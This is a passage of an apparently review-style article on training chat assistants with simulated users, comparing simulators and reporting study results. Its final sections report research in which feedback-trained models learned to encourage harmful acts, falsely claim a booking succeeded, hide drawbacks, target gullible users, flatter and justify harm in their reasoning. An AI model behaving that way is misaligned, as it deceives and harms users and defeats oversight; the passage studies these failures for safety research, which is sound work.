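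Real users also differed a lot from one another. In 35.3% of the 34 pairs of users who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one person reached the right answer. Among 186 pairs who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 41.9% gave interaction ratings that differed by more than one point out of ten. Some of this is chance, but the differences suggest that several futures with one simulated user, as in CollabLLM, cover only part of the variation that an assistant will meet.

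Despite these differences, simulated users were fairly good at telling better assistants from worse ones. Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document, and compared the ratings from simulated and real conversations. With ordinary prompts, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, where 1 would mean that both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order. With profiles, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

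A look-ahead reward has to rank several replies from a single model, which is harder than comparing the nine assistants. Those assistants ranged from small open models to GPT-4o, while replies from one model probably differ much less. A simulator can be good enough to compare the assistants but too crude to rank the replies.

Profiles that described only a person's writing style did little to improve agreement with human ratings. In mathematics, the most helpful profiles described how the person interacts, such as how fully they answer and how often they ask for clarification. Simulating a user's reactions accurately may therefore matter more than reproducing their typos.

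### Answers of four words instead of thirty

A large difference in style had little visible effect in one test with a household robot. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in simulated homes to fetch objects and to ask the user when a request was ambiguous. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the user. The researchers checked 50 of its answers by hand and found that 47 were accurate and detailed enough, two were too vague and one was wrong.

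They then ran the trained agent on 50 tasks with Gemini as the user and again with a real person. The person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2, yet the agent completed 27 tasks with the person and 29 with Gemini. The small difference makes sense because, when the agent asks which of two clocks to bring, "the white one" is as useful as a long sentence. The agent mostly did worse when the person's answer didn't single out one object.

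The test was small and apparently involved only one person. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 23 percentage points worse with the person to 15 points better.

It also leaves open how much of the benefit of training carries over to people. Reinforcement learning had raised success on ambiguous requests from 36.9% to 56.9% with the simulated user, but Mi and colleagues didn't report testing the version from before that training with the person. Short replies could also do more harm with a writing assistant, whose questions rarely have answers as simple as a colour.

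### Changing only the simulator

To find out how much an assistant loses by training with a simulator, researchers have to train the same assistant with different simulators and let people compare the results, since measuring a simulator's realism doesn't show this loss. Suh and colleagues ran such a comparison with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba.

They trained copies of it with GRPO, sampling five conversations of up to five exchanges for each task. Two judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, read each finished conversation and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The starting model, the judges, their instructions and the algorithm stayed the same. Only the simulator changed, although every version was built on Qwen2.5-14B:

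| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Role-played | Role-played |
| Role-play with real openings | From a real user | Role-played |
| Role-play with personas | From a real user | Role-played, with a randomly chosen persona |
| Fine-tuned | From a real user | From a model trained on real users' messages |

The basic role-play used CollabLLM's prompt, including its instruction to make little effort. The personas added an impatient user, one who asked about unrelated things, and one who typed carelessly. The fine-tuned simulator learned from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, which contains real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the simulators got a short summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant never saw.

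For the study with people, the researchers recruited 283 participants on the website Prolific and largely followed CollabLLM's procedure, with the same types of document and similar planning questions. Participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, rather than using one assistant as in CollabLLM. They picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns.

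| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play | Untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Ties count as half a win. Training with the role-played user made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned one gave a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long. Participants liked the thorough drafts of the assistant trained with the role-played user, but often called them stiff and heavy on bullet points.

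The fine-tuned simulator's conversations began with real openings, unlike those of the basic role-play. Participants never tried an assistant trained with role-play and real openings, so the study doesn't show that the fine-tuned simulator's later messages caused the whole difference.

### What the benchmark adds

WildBench allows that comparison with 1,024 real conversations from WildChat that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant reads each conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Three language models that had no part in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements, and the majority decides.

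| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also won 60.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained on real openings and role-play, so the later messages matter too. The benefit of personas is less certain, because the assistant trained with them won only 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error.

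WildBench probably makes the fine-tuned simulator look better than it is, because the simulator was trained on other conversations from the same collection. The Prolific participants had no such connection to the training data, and the assistant's lead over the untrained model was smaller with them, though the tasks also differed.

Role-play wasn't clearly more useful with a larger model. The assistant trained with Qwen3-32B playing the personas won 52.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the older Qwen2.5-14B, again within the margin of error. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that more capable models don't reliably play customers more realistically.

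Making the fine-tuned simulator larger did help, but mostly at the top of the size range. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator won 56.8% of comparisons against the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, and 75.0% against the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns real users' behaviour more accurately when it trains on their messages, but only becomes more fluent when it role-plays.

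The benefit also depended on the task. Training with a more realistic simulated user apparently improved how the assistant dealt with people, but not its ability to solve harder problems. In creative writing, role-playing and editing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more requirements than the one trained with basic role-play (by 12.9, 11.8 and 10.2 points, respectively). In mathematics and coding, the difference wasn't significant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also gave more specific, clearer and more balanced replies than the untrained assistant, but its calculations and code were no more accurate.

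For look-ahead rewards, this suggests that the simulator matters most where success depends on what the user wants. But it doesn't establish that role-play is good enough for code and mathematics. WildBench tests only a single reply, so it can't show whether an assistant asks for a missing detail and then uses the answer to write a correct program.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also had each trained assistant talk to simulators that it hadn't trained with. One of them learned from a separate set of WildChat conversations, held in a different period and with different assistants. These are average judge scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

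| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants score about equally well with the role-played user, but with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained on basic role-play scores about 10 points below the best. Testing each assistant only with the simulator it was trained with, as CollabLLM's simulated experiments do, would have hidden this gap.

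The gap also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on. Scores fell in later turns, and fell faster for the assistant trained with role-play and real openings. With a role-played user, both the scores and the gap stayed roughly flat.

Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheaper substitute for studies with people. The tests are useful but can still mislead. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with the fine-tuned simulators, but people had no preference between the two. This may be partly because the tasks differed. It may also be because these scores seem to come from the same judges as the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly, which changing the simulator wouldn't reveal.

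The results also seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuned UserLM-8B was a less realistic customer than GPT-4o-mini, since Suh and colleagues built their simulator in much the same way as UserLM-8B and from the same kind of data. But a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, and UserLM-8B sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to do poorly on τ-bench too. A simulator trained on open-ended chats may be realistic in such chats but poor at playing a customer with a precise goal.

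### How much carries over to look-ahead rewards

Suh and colleagues gave one reward to each complete conversation, while CollabLLM and RLFF-ESC branch several simulated futures from a reply. Applying Suh and colleagues' results to those two methods is therefore an inference.

There is reason to expect a similar problem, because branching makes the comparison between replies fairer without making the simulated user any more realistic.

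A short look-ahead window might reduce the harm by giving the simulator's errors less time to build up. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but they warn that an assistant might then miss the later benefit of asking a question.

CollabLLM gets only half of this protection. Each reward looks just two turns ahead, but the conversation before it is also simulated. By the fourth turn, the policy is replying to a history shaped by role-played messages from the start, so it is trained on situations that real users may rarely create. When RLFF-ESC uses ESConv, it starts from real people's conversations, but it then simulates up to eight turns.

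### Why CollabLLM's writers still noticed a difference

In Wu and colleagues' study, writers who used CollabLLM gave their documents top ratings more often than those who used the plain model, even though CollabLLM was trained with a role-played user. Suh and colleagues used the same role-play prompt and the same kinds of writing task but found no gain.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since a small benefit from role-play would fit both. CollabLLM's lead in document ratings was uncertain, and the interval for the 50.6% win rate extends to nearly 55%.

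Differences in training could also explain the results. CollabLLM's simulated user had a complete article as its goal, so a good question could draw out definite preferences. The role-played user in the later study had only a short summary of what it wanted and had to make up the rest. Wu and colleagues also trained CollabLLM's writing assistant on writing tasks, while Suh and colleagues trained theirs on general chats and then tested it on writing.

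The rewards also differed. CollabLLM's interactivity score directly favours relevant questions, while the later study's judges scored only helpfulness. An assistant can raise its helpfulness score by writing fuller and tidier drafts, and participants noticed this kind of drafting in the assistant trained with role-play. People who wrote with CollabLLM mostly reacted to how engaging it was, which the interactivity score rewards.

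The base models also differed. CollabLLM started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the later study from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which may be less able to use a user's answers to improve a text. The model that simulated the user seems a less likely cause. CollabLLM used GPT-4o-mini and the later study used Qwen2.5-14B. Zhou and colleagues' main results don't include Qwen2.5-14B, but its 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.5 on their index, close to GPT-4o-mini's 72.1.

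The form of the rating may matter more. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout and rated the finished document and the whole experience. In the later study, participants chose between two replies at every turn, which is close to giving an immediate reward. Someone who sees a clarifying question next to a finished draft may well pick the draft, even if the question would have led to a better text. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so an assistant often had to build on the other assistant's work and couldn't follow its own plan over several turns. This format may therefore hide some of the benefit that look-ahead training aims for, although the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won.

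On the other hand, CollabLLM's participants had instructions to cooperate with the assistant, which may have enlarged its gain.

The goal document and the reward seem to be the strongest explanations because they change what the assistant learns, while the rating format changes only what people can notice. Researchers could separate these causes by training the same model twice with CollabLLM's reward, once with the role-played user and once with a fine-tuned simulated user. Each participant would then write a whole document with one of the two assistants, without being told to cooperate.

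## Making simulated users behave more like people

Suh and colleagues improved their simulator by fine-tuning it on real chats, and people preferred the assistant trained with it. Other researchers have tried more elaborate methods, such as copying a better role-player, training the simulator until a judge mistakes its messages for a person's, or adding what the user thought of each reply. The evidence that these more elaborate simulators produce better assistants comes almost entirely from other language models rather than people.

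### Calibrating a small simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, start from a problem they call *context distribution shift*, in which the conversation histories an assistant is trained on differ from those it encounters in use. One cause is training on fixed records, which don't show the consequences of the assistant's own earlier replies. REFUEL also avoids this problem. Training in live simulated conversations solves it, but can still cause the shift if the simulated user doesn't react like a real one.

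They give a limit for the second error:

$$\left|J_{\mathrm{real}}-J_{\mathrm{sim}}\right|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$J$ is the assistant's expected total reward with real or simulated users, $H$ is the number of turns, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulator's reactions at turn $i$ are from real ones. Early errors count most because they can affect every later turn. If $\delta_i$ is the same $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is 28$\delta$ for seven turns and 105$\delta$ for fourteen, so it roughly quadruples when the conversation doubles in length.

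Wang and colleagues conclude that a realistic simulator is a mathematical necessity. But the error bound grows this fast only because the formula adds up a reward from every turn. Their experiments reward only the final result, so the bound there grows linearly with the number of turns, like the earlier bound of $n\varepsilon$.

The method has three steps:

1. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, plays the user in chats with the untrained assistant. Its prompt closely resembles CollabLLM's and includes the user's goal. This produces 1,860 conversations about mathematics and 16,028 about documents.
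2. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B learns to reproduce the user's messages from these conversations.
3. The researchers freeze this simulator and train the assistant, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, with GRPO. They sample 32 conversations of up to seven rounds per task. The reward is the final document's BLEU score, or 1 for a correct answer in mathematics.

The main text describes the data for the second step as real human interactions, but according to the appendix, Qwen3-235B wrote the user's side. The simulator is therefore calibrated to a larger model playing the user. Qwen3-235B also judges the mathematics answers and plays the user in the tests, so the simulator has been trained to imitate the same user that the assistant is tested with.

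| Assistant | Documents: BLEU | Documents: tokens | Mathematics: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| CollabLLM's offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2,380 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |
| Trained on fixed conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Trained with role-played Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Trained with the calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

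Training with the role-played Qwen2.5-7B made the writing assistant worse than it was without training. BLEU fell by 6 points, and the assistant wrote about 60% more text. Calibrating the simulator more than made up for this loss, so the choice of simulator mattered for document writing.

The other differences are less convincing. On documents, the calibrated simulator beat fixed conversations by 0.8 points, and in mathematics it beat the role-played simulator by 2.2. Both gaps are within the spread of the three runs. The comparison with CollabLLM also uses its offline version, which did worse than the version trained on fresh simulations.

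The experiment shows that a small simulator can be fine-tuned to copy a large one in less than an hour per task on eight GPUs. It doesn't establish whether the large simulator behaves like a person, and no people tried the resulting assistant.

### Rewarding messages that pass for a real user's

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulators on messages that people wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce one recorded message, though the same person could have written many others. The researchers instead reward the simulator for any message that a judge can't tell from the real one, as in the Turing test.

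The data come from two collections, one of chats between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and one of Reddit discussions. The simulator, Qwen3-8B, gets some of a person's earlier conversations, a summary of their traits and the current conversation. It first learns by imitation and then writes four candidates for the person's next message.

A much larger model compares each candidate with the real message, without knowing which is which. Its score $s$ runs from 1, if it is confident that the person wrote the real message, to 7, if it is confident that they wrote the candidate. The reward is

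$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't choose, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. They also penalize messages that are too much longer or shorter than the original.

For comparison, they trained the same starting model with two other rewards. The likelihood reward is higher when the simulator's private reasoning makes the real message more probable. The similarity reward is higher when a candidate covers the same points as the real message.

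Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, rated the messages from Turing training the most human-like on both collections. These messages also matched the content of the real ones about as well as those from similarity training did. GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter model that served as the judge during training sounded little more human than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, because they wrote long, heavily hedged messages.

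The researchers then asked 360 people to guess which of two messages the real user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's message. Each figure comes from 600 guesses and has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

If people can't tell the simulator's messages from real ones, they should pick the simulator's half the time. By that standard, imitation and similarity training had already reached the target in chat, and Turing training overshot it at 57%. People took its messages for the real ones more often than they recognised the real ones, which the cap was supposed to prevent. Wang and colleagues still count the 57% as a success, and it is significantly higher than the other two chat results.

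A result near 50% can also mean the participants were bad at the task. Sonnet identified the real message more accurately than they did in most conditions. The human test therefore doesn't show which simulator is most realistic. It also didn't include the likelihood reward.

Each test evaluates one message at the end of a real conversation, so the tests don't measure whether the simulator stays realistic over several turns of its own. In one published chat example, the real user abruptly changes the subject, while every model continues from the assistant's last reply. Wang and colleagues did not use these simulators to improve assistants, which they leave for future work.

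### Letting the simulated user rate the assistant

Someone who finds a reply incomplete may rephrase their request without complaining, so even a simulator that imitates their next message well may not show what they thought of the reply. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) therefore train simulators to write a private assessment before each message. It contains the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and whether the user will criticise the assistant, praise it or do neither. It also briefly summarises any criticism or praise.

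WildChat doesn't record what its users thought, so for each user message after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the user's opinion of the assistant's previous reply from the conversation up to and including that message. This produced about 239,000 assessments, of which 84.6% were neutral, 14.2% critical and 1.3% positive. Versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters were then trained to generate both the assessments and the user messages.

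Naous and colleagues compared these ratings with people's ratings of the 909 conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected for *SimulatorArena*. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the trained 4-billion-parameter simulator and 0.24 for an untrained one of the same size with a role-play prompt. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 with training and 0.34 without, and the difference was not significant. Training clearly helped the small simulator, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how people ranked the conversations.

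The simulators were also too lenient. On held-out WildChat conversations, the small simulator criticised the assistant in 55% of the cases where the real user had done so, compared with 42% for the role-played version and 59% for a version fine-tuned only on messages.

Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with GRPO. Each conversation began with a real user's message and lasted three turns, and the reward was the average rating across those turns. This is a limited form of look-ahead. If a clarifying question gets a 3 and the next two replies each get a 5, the average is 4.33, which beats three replies rated 4. If the simulated user gives the question a 2 instead, the average drops to 4 and the question has no advantage.

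They compared this reward with ratings from a separate judge, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how many of WildBench's requirements the assistants met and how much computation the training took. All the simulators have 4 billion parameters.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8 | – |
| Role-played | Judge | 39.8 | 5.26 |
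| Role-played | Simulator | 40.5 | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Judge | 40.6 | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | Judge | 41.1 | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | Simulator | 41.4 | 2.45 |

Training with any of these simulators added at least 11 points, while the best setup beat the worst by less than 2. When the researchers sampled replies three times from each finished assistant, the spread in scores was as large as 1 point. That spread doesn't include variation between training runs, so the order of the five setups is uncertain.

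The saving in computation is much clearer. Using the simulator's own rating instead of the judge's cut total computation by 55%. But doing the same with the role-played simulator cut it by 60% and produced an assistant almost as good, so the saving comes from dropping the judge, not from training the simulator on assessments.

Gemini also graded the final assistants, so its judgments influenced both the simulator's training and the test. The test covers single replies, and no people compared the assistants.

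### Learning from what users say they thought

*MIMESIS* uses thoughts that users reported themselves, instead of guesses like Gemini's reconstructions. In the ThoughtTrace dataset, users explain why they sent a message and how they reacted to the assistant's previous reply. The simulator learns to write such a thought before each message it sends.

The researchers also found 13 recurring habits in these conversations, such as hiding one's criteria, gradually changing the requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The simulator trains on these habits in customer-support scenarios and earns a reward when a habit appears at the right moment, seems natural and fits the facts of the case.

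If a simulated user always answers questions, training it to ignore some could correct that bias, but only if it ignores them about as often as people do.

To check whether simulated users make tasks as hard as people do, the researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The agent completed 82.4 to 84.4% of tasks when three leading general-purpose models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

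However, Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for people paired with an agent based on GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reuses that figure, part of the gap may come from the better agent rather than from easier customers.

The researchers then trained agents in eight environments, with either their own simulator or GPT-5.5 playing the user. The agents trained with their simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine user models they hadn't trained with. They therefore probably hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator, though the nine language models may share faults that people don't have.

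### Sounding human and reacting correctly

A look-ahead reward compares replies, so the simulator has to accurately reproduce how a user's reactions would differ between them. Even a simulator that imitates people's typos and slang perfectly is useless for training if it reacts the same way to good and bad replies.

Recorded chats are a poor source for this difference because each history is followed by only one reply and one reaction. The Turing judge can therefore compare simulated and real reactions only for the reply the user saw, but training then rewards the assistant for replies that no recorded user saw.

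*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulator can write believable messages but still fail to capture how a reply affects the user. Suppose a shop's assistant can recommend one of two products. Shoppers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The assistant in the recorded conversations recommended each equally often, so half of those conversations ended in a purchase.

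Researchers often label such conversations afterwards and train the simulator to follow the label. If the label is "makes a purchase", the simulated shopper buys whatever the assistant recommends. If labels are drawn at the recorded rate, both products sell 50% of the time in simulation, and the real difference of 60 percentage points is lost. A look-ahead reward would then give the assistant no reason to recommend the better product, even if every simulated shopper sounded human.

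Labels that look like personality traits can have the same flaw. "Easily frustrated" may describe someone the old assistant frustrated with bad answers, and a simulated user given that label will then get angry with a good assistant too. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only facts that were fixed before the conversation, or having the simulator update the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. The assessments by Naous and colleagues fit the second approach, because they depend only on the conversation up to the user's message.

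Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this with recorded conversations between people and 13 assistants for buying shoes, each with its own style. They trained simulators on nine of the assistants and tested them with the other four. These are the results for an extremely terse one:

| User | Words per message | Negative sentiment | Step-by-step refinement of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 41.3% |
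| Simulator with a label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Simulator with a state updated every turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| The same, with the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 40.9% |

The last simulator comes very close, but it has to be given the assistant's written instructions. In look-ahead training, those instructions can stay the same while the assistant's behaviour changes, so the third row is probably a better guide to how well a simulator would do in training. The figures are also averages, and a simulator could match them while reacting wrongly to particular replies.

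A more direct test would be to show real people one of two replies, chosen at random, at the same point in a conversation. Researchers could then check whether the simulator predicts which reply works better, and by how much. They would have to repeat the test as the assistant learned to write new kinds of replies. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated navigation task. Its method detected errors in the simulated wind in a narrow passage, then concentrated further training there until the simulator was accurate.

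### Why emotional support is harder

Realistic simulators need records of real people, and in emotional support those records are private. The Turing method needs several earlier conversations from the same person, which could include intimate details if that person is in therapy. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that writes convincingly as a particular person could also be used for impersonation and fraud.

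Public chats are easier to get, but simulators trained on them may learn the wrong reactions. The instructions given to Gemini for inferring users' opinions in WildChat focus on things a user can see at a glance, such as the format or a missing part of the answer, but a supportive reply can do everything the person asked and still hurt them. The simulators in *MICA* and *EIBench* have an explicit emotional state, but language models determine how each reply changes it.

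Rare crises are hard to simulate even with good data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics. The researchers trained simulators on 10,000 rows of recorded walking data that included no falls. The simulators predicted new recordings accurately, but at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. The control policies used in those episodes fell in all 80 episodes run outside the learned simulator. Training had led the policies into movements that the simulator wrongly treated as safe.

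A simulated help-seeker trained on ordinary conversations could be just as misleading. If nobody in its data became suicidal after a careless reply, a dialogue model trained with it might never be penalized for such a reply. Researchers can't ethically fill this gap by trying careless replies on people in crisis. They could use records of conversations that went badly, or have clinicians write the reactions, but the clinicians would again be imitating users.

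People who leave without explanation are also missing from the data. Naous and colleagues attach every assessment to a message the user sent, so the last reply in a conversation never gets one. Suppose 100 people receive a cold reply. Sixty leave and would have rated it 1, while the other 40 write back and would rate it 4. The average rating is 4 among those who write back, but 2.2 among all 100. People may also leave because the last reply helped, so treating every departure as a failure would make some replies look worse than they were.

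Some effects of a conversation appear only after it ends. Someone may thank the assistant and then lie awake worrying, or dislike a suggestion but call a doctor the next morning. A simulator trained only on transcripts can't learn either outcome. Researchers could ask people a week later how they are and train a reward model to predict their answers from the conversation. They would also need to find out what happened to the people who didn't answer, since those who got worse may be the least likely to reply.

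## When the simulated user or the judge rewards the wrong thing

Even a simulator that reproduces people's reactions perfectly can give the wrong reward, because it predicts which replies will please people, and people sometimes like replies that harm them.

Meta ran into this problem with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies people would mark with a heart in the Meta AI chatbot, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a Llama model. People give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a chat on a friendly note. When hearts had too much weight in the reward, the assistant started adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts than the baseline, but it scored lower on the researchers' measures of helpfulness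 and safety.

Needless agreement can do more harm than a needless goodbye, which does little. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 people got advice from AI models, and some discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants gave higher quality ratings to sycophantic replies, which flatter the user or agree too readily, and trusted the sycophantic model more, even though its replies made them less inclined to act for other people's benefit.

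Some harms appear outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks or used no AI. Those with a sycophantic assistant felt better after each conversation than those with a neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. In another of their studies, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so an accurate simulation of these people would reward sycophancy.

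### Learning which users reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested early on what a model learns from users like this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
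|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience they had if they tried it | To leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it |
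| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method, KTO, is related to DPO but learns from single replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs of replies. The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

The therapy-like and political conversations contain a single reply, so their reward is immediate. The advice setting comes closest to look-ahead. The simulated user acts on the advice, enjoys the experience and then rates the assistant more highly in the rest of the conversation. The model therefore earns more reward by steering the user towards the harmful act, and the conversation ends before any long-term harm appears. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

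Most people in a therapy-like conversation wouldn't reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. A few users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

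Two remedies largely failed. One was mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a question that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know why the model asked it.

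Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have solved the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in sales, elections and social media, where training on feedback from simulated audiences improved performance but also increased harmful behaviour.

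### Lower standards for every user

Williams and colleagues' model could tell from the conversation which users to target. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when users hide their wishes. It used the simulated support conversations from *RLVER*, where the reward is the user's final emotion score. In 24.6% of the original user profiles, the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

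Wang and colleagues had described RLVER as resistant to reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the designers intended). They seem to have meant mainly that the model didn't succeed just by writing more. Zhang and colleagues looked for a different problem by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B with between 0% and 50% validation-seeking users. They then tested the copies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

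The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. After training without validation-seekers, the model endorsed 34 to 36% of the at-fault posters. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that rate by about 3 points.

The model could have lost its ability to recognise fault, or it could have become readier to endorse everyone. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. The measure $d'$, used earlier for clarifying questions, captures the ability to tell the two groups apart. The *criterion* captures how reluctant the model is to endorse anyone:

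$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of posters not at fault whom the model endorses, and $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The untrained model has a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. On average, making half the users validation-seekers lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. Converting back gives an $H$ of about 79% and an $F$ of about 49%. The model distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, but it endorsed both more readily.

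Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect. In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the model's endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 12.7 points on average, and by 11.1 points when the posters asked it to tell them if they were wrong.

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in Williams and colleagues' study. It endorsed at least 96% of posters whose goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

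RLVER's reward depends on how a conversation ends, so the rise in endorsement is an observed failure of look-ahead training. But the experiment didn't include a reward for individual replies, so it can't show whether looking ahead made the problem better or worse. It also mainly used one model and one simulator, and tested single replies rather than conversations.

### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

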